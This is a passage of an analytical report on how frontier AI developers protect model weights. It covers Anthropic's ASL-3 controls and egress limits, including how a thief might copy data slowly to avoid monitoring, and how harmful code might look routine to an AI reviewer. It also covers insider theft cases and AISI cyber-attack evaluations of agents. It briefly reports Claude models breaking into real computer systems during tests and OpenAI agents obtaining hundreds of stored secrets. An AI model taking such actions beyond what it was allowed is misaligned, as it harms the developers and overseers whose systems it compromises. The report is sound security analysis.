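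### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

A second dispute, in November 2025, concerned staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) noted that customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and inferred that copies of the weights are stored in many of those companies' ordinary data centers. He argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably read their memory. Since Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, Habryka concluded that it was probably in breach of its policy.

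Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. He added by email that the May amendment dealt with Habryka's concern because it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 must protect against.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that this threat was outside the policy. He doubted that these companies had such espionage teams or that their executives would approve a theft while AI was at its current level. His own worry about these models was terrorism by individuals or small groups. He thought that containing this threat required Anthropic to have security that stopped most opportunistic attackers.

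Habryka estimated that the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included cloud staff, but that readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy refers to access to systems that process the weights, which is much broader than authorized access to the weights.

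Karnofsky said that, as he understood the policy, Anthropic still had to resist a partner's employee who could physically reach the machines but wasn't authorized to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic did resist such people, though he said he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic did.

Theft by one of these companies seems improbable, and Habryka himself put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6 percent. An intruder or a bribed technician in one of their data centers is a more ordinary danger. Anthropic says it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections, so its weights are only as secure as the partner that applies those controls least carefully. Karnofsky promised to argue for clearer wording in the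 next version of the policy.

### More than 100 new controls

Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls to those it already had under ASL-2. The new controls address six stages or kinds of attack, from compromising a laptop to removing the weights file. Most are standard practice at security-conscious companies.

The most important protection against insiders is two-party authorization. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic discussed this control as early as July 2023 in its post *Frontier Model Security*, which recommended protecting AI models far more strictly than other commercial technology.

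Two-party authorization applies to the people classed as sophisticated insiders under ASL-3. Anthropic has defenses against them but doesn't claim that those defenses are strong enough. Two employees working together could get around the rule, and so could one employee with a believable excuse.

Software allowlisting lets company computers run only approved programs. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it shouldn't start. Anthropic claims only that this blocks "less sophisticated malware" when combined with its monitoring software. A more skilled attacker can misuse an approved program, such as a web browser, without installing anything.

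Change management makes it harder to plant a flaw in Anthropic's own code. Some changes to the code that protects the weights need extra reviewers, and a designated team is in charge of the most critical parts. Authors must also sign their changes cryptographically. To avoid slowing everyone down, Claude helps review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. The protection therefore depends partly on how easily an attacker could write harmful code that looks routine to an AI reviewer.

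Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls in October 2024. It included fake model weights to trap intruders, regular sweeps of offices for listening devices, and clearance levels to limit who learned about training techniques. The last two would also protect algorithmic insights. Anthropic's May 2025 report mentions traps for intruders but not sweeps or clearance levels. The omission doesn't show that Anthropic dropped them, because the report covers many controls in only a line or two.

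Anthropic disclosed few figures, but it did report security staffing. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it expected ASL-3 to require. A year earlier, it had put the share at around 8 percent and expected it to grow. The two figures may not count the same jobs, and because the company was hiring quickly, the number of security staff may have risen even if their share fell.

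Anthropic also said it still had to resolve "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls and get better at tracking how quickly it did so. A single exception can matter more than many working controls if it offers a route to the weights, and outsiders don't know how many exceptions there were.

### How much time an egress limit buys

Anthropic considered its most unusual control to be a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It called the first version "preliminary" and published neither the limit nor the size of its weights, so the table uses invented figures to show how such a limit works. The figures are for a 2-terabyte file and a thief who uses the entire permitted rate. In the last column, the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, which makes the stolen model slightly worse.

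| Limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |

A limit on transfer speed doesn't prevent theft by itself, but it gives the defender more time to notice, so its value depends on how good the defender is at detecting the transfer. Suppose Anthropic had a 5 percent chance each day of discovering the transfer and could stop it at once. At 100 megabytes per second, the thief would get the full file about 99 percent of the time. At 1 megabyte per second, the thief would get the full file about 30 percent of the time and a compressed file about 74 percent of the time. If the daily chance of discovery rose to 20 percent, the thief would get the full file at the slower rate less than 1 percent of the time.

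Even this calculation overstates the defender's chances, because it assumes the same chance of discovery every day. Anthropic looks for unusual bandwidth use, but a thief could copy the file slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic. The limit also has to cover every connection out of the protected systems, including those in partners' data centers. It doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

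In May 2025, Anthropic expected its limits on outgoing data to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, but it had not yet reached that point. To set any limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it said this had already improved its ability to detect intrusions. It also saw the limits as practice for isolated networks, in case it eventually needed them.

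### What Anthropic has reported since

The ASL-3 minimum that Anthropic kept in its 2026 policy includes security controls and filters on what the model will answer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to describe its security in regular reports. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on notable security controls. The next edition came out on August 14 and covers the period up to July 15.

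The August edition describes an incident relevant to detection, in which a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that they used the key for things outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

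Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but it learned of the problem from an outside tip, after the contractors had already had access for some time. In the invented example above, a thief limited to 1 megabyte per second would need only about three weeks to copy the weights. Anthropic might notice such a theft sooner, since it may monitor outgoing data much more closely than contractors' accounts. One reader of the August report noted that offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after the fact, did not yet cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

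Much of what Anthropic has published since ASL-3 is about what its models might do rather than who might steal them. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on August 31, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Those steps limit the damage a model can do but don't make its weights much harder for an outsider to steal.

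In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas. The first it lists is security, which it describes as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models.

### What Anthropic has conceded about states

Anthropic has never claimed that ASL-3 would stop a determined state. The table lists its public statements on this since March 2025, including some about the stronger protection that stopping one would require.

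| Date | Where | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Policy version 2.1 | ASL-3 does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| May 14, 2025 | Policy version 2.2 | It does not cover any insider compromised by a state |
| May 22, 2025 | ASL-3 report | "Nation-state attackers" and groups of similar skill are out of scope |
| May 22, 2025 | ASL-3 announcement | The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers |
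| November 2025 | Karnofsky's reply to Habryka | For current models, stopping most opportunistic attackers is enough |
| February 24, 2026 | Policy version 3.0 | Anthropic cannot commit alone to the security it recommends to the industry, which for automated research is roughly SL4 |
| May 2026 | Roadmap | Isolated networks may not be feasible within one to two years |

Anthropic's explanation changed over this period. In 2025, it said that its models weren't dangerous enough in a state's hands to need such protection, which becomes less convincing as models get better at research. By 2026, it was recommending that protection for more capable models and saying that one company might not be able to provide it alone, though this explanation doesn't make the weights any safer.

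None of these statements includes an estimate of how likely a state would be to succeed. An out-of-scope attacker can still face two-party authorization, monitoring and egress limits. Karnofsky also said that Anthropic would treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident. The statements do show that Anthropic doesn't claim to meet SL4, and a company has little reason to understate its own security.

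### OpenAI

OpenAI's public account is shorter. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having High capability in biology, a precaution like the one Anthropic took with Opus 4. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI said it protects its weights with access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls, monitoring, and teams for detecting intrusions and insider risk. Anthropic reported the same kinds of control, but OpenAI gave fewer details of how they work and did not say which class of attacker they should stop.

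The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had tightened its security. The company had sped up this work after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation. According to the newspaper, OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them, and used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. It also restricted who could know about new algorithms and products. During one project, staff had to check that a colleague was part of it before discussing it in a shared office.

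These rules protect algorithmic insights more directly than anything in Anthropic's ASL-3 report, although Anthropic may have similar ones. They would do little to prevent distillation. The account leaves out how much of OpenAI's work happens offline, including whether the weights of its best models are on the offline computers.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The pause is some of the best public evidence that OpenAI will interrupt valuable research for security. It also implies that some of that research had been running under weaker protections than OpenAI now thought necessary.

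In November, OpenAI described the protections for its research models more fully. It said it trains them without an internet connection and can stop their output within 35 seconds. At 100 megabytes per second, 3.5 gigabytes could be sent out in that time, which is less than 0.2 percent of a 2-terabyte file. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so this measure, like an egress limit, works only if someone notices a theft in time. OpenAI didn't say how quickly it expects to notice one, whether the measures would stop a state, or what RAND level Astra meets.

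### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind doesn't say in its 2025 framework which RAND level its current security meets. Google owns many data centers and designs its own AI chips, so unlike Anthropic, it doesn't have to send its models' weights to another cloud company. The risk that Habryka described mostly disappears when the developer is also the cloud provider. However, Google has a very large staff and doesn't say in the framework how many of them can access the weights.

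In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect weights only for its most dangerous models. The promises don't cover private models that Meta considers less dangerous, even though these could be valuable to a competitor.

xAI's claim that its security can stop motivated non-state thieves sounds similar to Anthropic's aim under ASL-3. But Anthropic backed its claim with a list of controls, a staffing figure and an explicit list of excluded attackers. xAI's policy gives no comparable evidence, so readers have to take the claim on trust.

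These differences in disclosure don't show which companies are more secure. Google could have the strongest protection of the five and say little about it, while Anthropic's openness about its exclusions makes it easier to criticize. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. For example, a thief could use a published egress limit to work out how slowly to copy the weights.

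### Who has checked

Outside parties have examined parts of Anthropic's security. It holds several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages security risks. These certifications, which thousands of ordinary technology companies also hold, show that Anthropic has a functioning security program, but the audits don't test whether a crime syndicate could steal its weights.

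Outside auditors reviewed an early design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and, according to the company, made important suggestions. A design audit can find missing controls, but it can't show whether the finished controls work. Anthropic also hires specialists to simulate attacks on its systems. Its ASL-3 report doesn't name the auditors or give the results of the audit or the simulated attacks.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also required the company to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. The review didn't have to consider whether the protections worked, so a reviewer could confirm that the right executives had approved a report on ASL-3 without checking whether the report was correct.

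Anthropic has since changed the rules. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, it began to require that public versions show where it has removed material. The same update required that at least 200 employees be able to read the complete text, rather than everyone with regular clearance. A false statement about security would be hard to hide from 200 colleagues, but few of them are likely to know whether the egress limits cover every connection.

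An outside team could test the most important claim. Anthropic could put a decoy file the size of its weights behind the same controls and give the team the resources of an OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate. Anthropic could then publish how much of the file the team removed before anyone noticed, without revealing how the controls work. The test would show how well ASL-3 performs against the attackers it is meant to stop, though it would reveal little about how it performs against states.

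## Breaches, leaks and insider thefts on record

From 2023 through December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. Hackers, employees and contractors have obtained other things from the leading developers, including chip designs, internal discussions and unauthorized use of a restricted model. Real breaches like these show what people have managed to take, but they are a rougher test of security than a staged theft, because nobody controls who attacks and failed attempts usually stay secret.

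The table sorts the main cases by what was leaked or stolen. The last column gives the weakest class of attacker that could have succeeded, based on RAND's definitions and the public facts. RAND has not rated these cases itself.

| What got out | Case | Route | Developer found out | Public found out | Lowest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Meta's first Llama models, March 2023 | Someone posted a download link | Once the link was up | At once | OC1 |
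| Weights | An older Mistral model, January 2024 | A customer's employee leaked a copy | Once the copy was online | Within days | OC3 (insider) |
| Code | Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | Anthropic published it by mistake | After publication | At once | None needed |
| Other secrets | Google's AI chip and data center designs, 2022–2023 | An engineer uploaded files to a personal account | Late 2023 | March 2024 | OC3 (insider) |
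| Other secrets | OpenAI's internal discussions, early 2023 | A hacker entered the messaging system | By April 2023 | July 2024 | OC1 or OC2 |
| Other secrets | xAI's confidential files, July 2025 (alleged) | A departing engineer copied them | By August 2025 | August 2025 | OC3 (insider) |
| Other secrets | OpenAI customers' contact details, November 2025 | An attacker broke into a supplier | November 2025 | November 2025 | OC2 |
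| Other secrets | OpenAI executives' meetings, September 2026 (alleged) | An engineer hid a recorder | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | OC3 (insider) |
| Use of a model | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractors exploited a flaw to get a key | After an outside tip | August 2026 | OC3 (insider) |

The OC3 entries can be misleading because RAND puts insiders in that class even if they have little money. Most of the insiders in the table used methods an amateur could afford, such as a notes app or a small recorder, but they would have had far more trouble without the access their jobs gave them.

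### Weights that leaked after the developer shared them

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them. The leak required no break-in and little technical skill, because Meta had already sent copies to approved applicants.

In January 2024, a copy of an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy was quantized, which means it stored the model's numbers less precisely to make the file smaller. It also carried a watermark, which can help a developer work out whose copy leaked but not recover it.

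Both files got out through people who had received them legitimately, so these leaks are evidence mainly about the risk of letting other organizations hold the weights, and only weakly about security inside Meta or Mistral. The risk remains, since Anthropic's models run in the data centers of three cloud companies, although those companies' customers don't receive copies of the weights.

Both leaks became known almost immediately because the leakers published the files. A spy or a competitor would have kept quiet, so the public record of weight leaks consists of the kind easiest to notice.

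### Linwei Ding and Google's data center secrets

The best-documented insider case, that of Linwei Ding, went to trial. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's March 2024 announcement of his indictment, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023.

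Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google had software to catch confidential data leaving its network, but according to the indictment, this method got around it.

At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors showed that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists designs for Google's AI chips and a custom networking card, and software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. It doesn't mention model weights. The documents would have helped someone build a supercomputer for training AI models, and Ding told potential investors that he could build one by copying and modifying Google's technology.

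Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reported that, in late 2023, Google heard that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. Security staff checked surveillance footage and found a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days in December when Ding was in China. Google did not discover the stolen documents until then, about 19 months after the first upload. It might have taken much longer to notice if Ding had stayed away from investor conferences.

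The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the espionage counts but not the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent program, but only in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

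The case is therefore good evidence that an employee could steal from Google for a private venture, but it is little help in assessing state espionage or how a skilled insider would fare. Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It is worrying for Google that such a theft went on for almost a year.

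Stealing weights the same way would have been much harder. If each of Ding's 2,000 pages held 3,000 characters, they would total about 6 megabytes. A 2-terabyte weights file is more than 300,000 times as large and can't be moved through a notes app. If outgoing data were limited to 1 megabyte per second, the weights would take 23 days to transfer and Ding's pages would take 6 seconds. Google could have protected its weights extremely well and still lost these documents.

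Ding's sentence was lighter than the original charges suggested. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that Chhabria sentenced him in September to just under a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. The prison term and the lost career might deter an engineer who plans to stay in the United States, but they would do less to deter one with a job and a welcoming government abroad.

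xAI made a comparable accusation in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. The company alleged that he copied confidential files in July, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. The suit came about a month after the alleged copying, whereas the Ding case took almost two years to become public. The accusation is about trade secrets going to a domestic competitor, which is a more ordinary motive than espionage, and the complaint by itself doesn't prove it.

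### Listening in at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI technology. A New York Times investigation made the breach public, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). According to Verdict, the hacker reached an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest advances, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI also said that its source code was safe, according to Paganini's *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (2024).

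OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or law enforcement, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a state's hackers would want to leave the same impression, and the FBI might have been able to check who was responsible. The public account doesn't explain how the hacker got in. A lone professional (OC2) could plausibly have done it, and an amateur (OC1) might have managed with a leaked password.

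The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after OpenAI's staff did. Fortune (2024) confirmed that OpenAI had not previously reported it. Executives said they kept quiet because the hacker had taken no customer information. Model weights aren't customer information either, so the same reasoning wouldn't have required OpenAI to announce their theft, though it might well have treated such a theft differently because it would have been far more serious.

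On September 30, 2026, a team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recorder in one of OpenAI's San Francisco conference rooms, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). It was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined its product team in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI announced the case four days later.

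The Justice Department alleges in its complaint that he installed the recorder on or about September 28. On October 5, security staff searched a bag he had left in another room and found a second, similar device, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. No court has yet ruled on whether he did it.

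Prosecutors later said in a court memorandum, summarized in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged Alfozan to return and join a Saudi AI initiative. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. His wife and son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. None of this proves that the Saudi government ordered the recording, since someone planning to change jobs could also want the information for himself.

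OpenAI found the first recorder about two days after Alfozan allegedly installed it, much sooner than Google detected Ding's theft. Regular sweeps for such devices seem to have worked here, and Anthropic included them in a list of planned controls it published in 2024. But prosecutors said Alfozan's phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder, so he may have captured more than the first one recorded in those two days. According to the memorandum, OpenAI executives met government officials in the bugged room around the time he installed the first recorder.

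Vetting might not have caught Alfozan. He had no criminal record and had been a permanent US resident since 2020. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and gave him a $2.2 million stock grant when he joined, so he doesn't fit the usual picture of an insider who needs money. Even with the private vetting in the draft SL5 standard, OpenAI would have had to rely largely on his own answers about foreign contacts.

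Alfozan allegedly used an AI chatbot, through his wife's account, to learn how to build and encrypt a recorder. If so, planting a good listening device now takes less skill, and RAND's classes depend partly on skill. OpenAI said it had found no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A conference room recorder couldn't have picked up the weights, but it could have picked up algorithmic insights.

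### Suppliers, contractors and mistakes

Attackers can also get at a developer through the companies it works with. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, and exported data about some of OpenAI's API customers, including names and email addresses. OpenAI announced this within about three weeks of the intrusion, but the theft of its own technical discussions stayed secret for more than a year, although those were presumably worth much more to a competitor. The most likely explanation is that customers have to be warned about fraud, whereas nobody outside a company needs to act when it loses a research idea.

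In August 2026, Anthropic reported that contractors had misused Mythos Preview. The contractors also worked for other companies. Press reports in April had described unauthorized use of the model through a vendor's systems, possibly the same incident. Either way, the people involved could ask the model questions but couldn't copy its weights.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public software release, and people copied it the same day. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. Claude Code runs on customers' computers and sends requests to a model elsewhere, so its source code contains no weights. The mistake shows that a security-conscious company's release process can let confidential material through. Accidentally releasing weights this way is much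 less likely, because a file of several terabytes would be hard to include in a software update by mistake.

In October 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #192* reported that red teamers, who attack systems to find flaws, had reached Anthropic's Slack workspace by exploiting vulnerabilities in third-party products. This is a secondhand account of a test, so it is weaker evidence than the cases in the table. The hacker at OpenAI in 2023 reached the same kind of target. According to the newsletter, both companies still rely heavily on Slack, which is convenient for research but puts many technical discussions in one place.

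These intruders were all people, but AI agents have also broken into systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents obtained hundreds of secrets stored in the company's systems.

### The distillation complaints against Chinese developers

American officials often call Chinese companies' copying of AI models theft, which makes it easy to confuse with stealing weights. In spring 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. They said that Chinese developers might be distilling American models without permission. Distillation can be legitimate, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The committees objected to distillation through fraudulent accounts,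 networks that disguise where requests come from, and other ways around access rules.

The accusations became more specific on July 22, when the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models, according to a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security. A joint report in November by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and said that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

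Distillation requires only a model's answers, so the accusation, even if entirely true, isn't evidence that anyone stole weights. It is slight evidence that the accused companies don't have them, because a company with stolen weights could run the model itself without paying for fake accounts or risking detection.

The complaints don't rule out weight theft, however. A company that had stolen a model could distill it into a new one and release only the new one, which might look to outsiders like a model distilled through an API. The joint report also has a classified annex, so the public doesn't know everything the committees know.

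Distillation may also be getting easier. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces, the record of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another. These traces are valuable for training because they contain the working as well as the answer. A rival that could collect them in bulk would have less reason to try to steal the weights, which is much harder.

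### What the absence of known thefts is worth

The lack of any known theft of frontier weights is some evidence that none has happened. The strength of that evidence depends on the chance, k, that a theft would have become public by now. Let p be the probability someone would have assigned to a theft before looking at the record. After they find no report of one, their probability should be p(1 − k) / (p(1 − k) + 1 − p).

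This example starts with an invented 20 percent estimate that a theft has occurred. If a theft had a 25 percent chance of becoming known, the lack of any report would lower the estimate only slightly, to about 16 percent. If that chance were 90 percent, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. The table also covers two other starting estimates.

| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
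|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 16% | 43% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |

A theft becomes public only if the developer notices it and the news then gets out. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance that a theft becomes public is 25 percent. In the 2023 case, OpenAI noticed the intrusion and kept it private, and the public learned of it only because people talked to a newspaper. Google took well over a year to notice the theft in the Ding case, but then went to the authorities quickly. A theft of weights would probably alarm more people inside a company than either of these did and so be harder to keep private, which means 50 percent may be too low for the chance that the news gets out. The chance that the developer notices may be below 50 percent if the thief copies the file slowly.

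Delay weakens the evidence further. Suppose that every theft becomes public 22 months after it starts, about as long as in the Ding case. Suppose also that a theft was equally likely to start in any of the 48 months from January 2023 to December 2026. Only thefts from the first 26 months would be public by the end of that period, so k would be about 54 percent and a starting estimate of 20 percent would fall to about 10 percent.

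Under the same assumption, any theft that started after February 2025 would still be secret. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the absence of a known theft would not show whether those protections work or whether newer models are secure. Twenty-two months may be too pessimistic, since the OpenAI recorder case became public in two weeks. But any thefts of the newest models, which matter most for automated research, have had the least time to become public.

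The absence of reported thefts is stronger evidence against theft by criminals or activists than against theft by states. A criminal group would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and an activist would publish them. A state that wanted a research advantage would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret, and many of RAND's national security experts believed that most top state operations never become public. Suppose the original 20 percent consists of a 10 percent chance of theft by criminals or activists and a 10 percent chance of theft by a state. Suppose also that a theft by criminals or activists would have a 90 percent chance of becoming known, compared with 10 percent for a theft by a state. If years pass and no theft becomes known, the estimate for criminals and activists drops to about 1 percent, while the estimate for states stays at 10 percent.

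With these numbers, the record is moderately reassuring about the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, but it provides almost no evidence about those that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. It would be more reassuring if states' secrets leak more often than assumed here, perhaps through defectors or rival intelligence agencies.

Even if it were clear that nobody had stolen the weights, that wouldn't prove the defenses are strong, because perhaps nobody capable has tried. Suppose there were a 10 percent chance that anyone had made a serious attempt, and such an attempt would succeed half the time. The chance of a theft would then be 5 percent, so the company would most likely have a clean record even though its defenses would stop only half of serious attempts. As models get better at research, more states will have a reason to try to steal them, so a clean record from 2023 to 2026 is a weak basis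 for predicting future thefts.

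## Evidence from AI agents: cyber tests and the 2026 incidents

Capable AI makes weights harder to protect in two ways. Outsiders can use it to attack with less skill, money or time than RAND assumed in 2024. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, also work inside a developer's own systems and can misuse their access as a human insider would. The evidence about outside attackers comes mainly from simulations, while the evidence about agents misusing access comes from real break-ins, which OpenAI and other developers began to disclose in July 2026.

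### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack called The Last Ones, in which a model must steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and that a model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

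Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

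With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent for three successes and about 26 to 88 percent for six, so these results alone don't prove that the newer version is better. But AISI's larger set of shorter tasks shows rapid improvement. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

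The simulation is easier than a real attack because the network is small, the model starts with access to it, no defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of simulated networks, gives some reason for doubt, because its agents often missed hidden ways in, fell for decoys and left warning signs when they faced defenses.

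Noise matters a great deal for weight theft because, on a monitored network, a noisy failed attempt could get the attacker thrown out before a second one. If the attacker could make two independent attempts, each with a 60 percent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 84 percent.

### Whether a 2024 benchmark still earns its level

Twenty hours of expert work is well within the several weeks that RAND allows a lone professional (OC2). The AISI results therefore suggest mainly that AI can give amateurs (OC1) some of a professional's skill. They don't show that it can give a criminal gang the capabilities of a state. The cost may also be within an amateur's reach. RAND's 2024 upper limit for the cost of running a model was half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 100 million tokens would cost $500. Even at ten times the price, an attempt would fit OC2's $10,000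 budget.

Systems at SL3 and above must also withstand attackers with rarer abilities, such as a steady supply of zero-days. If AI made such an ability easy enough to obtain that OC2's feasibility score rose from 1 to 2, RAND's method would move the safeguards against it from SL3 down to SL2. A company that had installed every SL2 measure in 2024 might then fail to stop the attackers SL2 is meant to keep out, even with all of those measures still in place.

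Someone could instead define each class by a fixed level of skill, so that a gang with good AI moves up a class. The company would then keep its security level, but that level would no longer cover the gang. Either way, the company needs more protection against the same people.

Better hacking tools most weaken the controls that rely on software flaws being rare or slow to exploit. They weaken an air gap or a hardware limit on outgoing data less, because skill at finding software flaws doesn't create a physical connection. They also don't make it much easier to bribe an engineer.

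Defenders can use AI too, and a frontier developer can use its newest model to look for flaws in its own systems before outsiders have an equally good tool. Developers also restrict access to their most capable hacking models, so weaker groups don't get them immediately. That head start may be short, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A developer that has only maintained its 2024 controls is therefore probably less secure against criminals than it was then, though nobody can tell how much less from tests in an undefended simulation.

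### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

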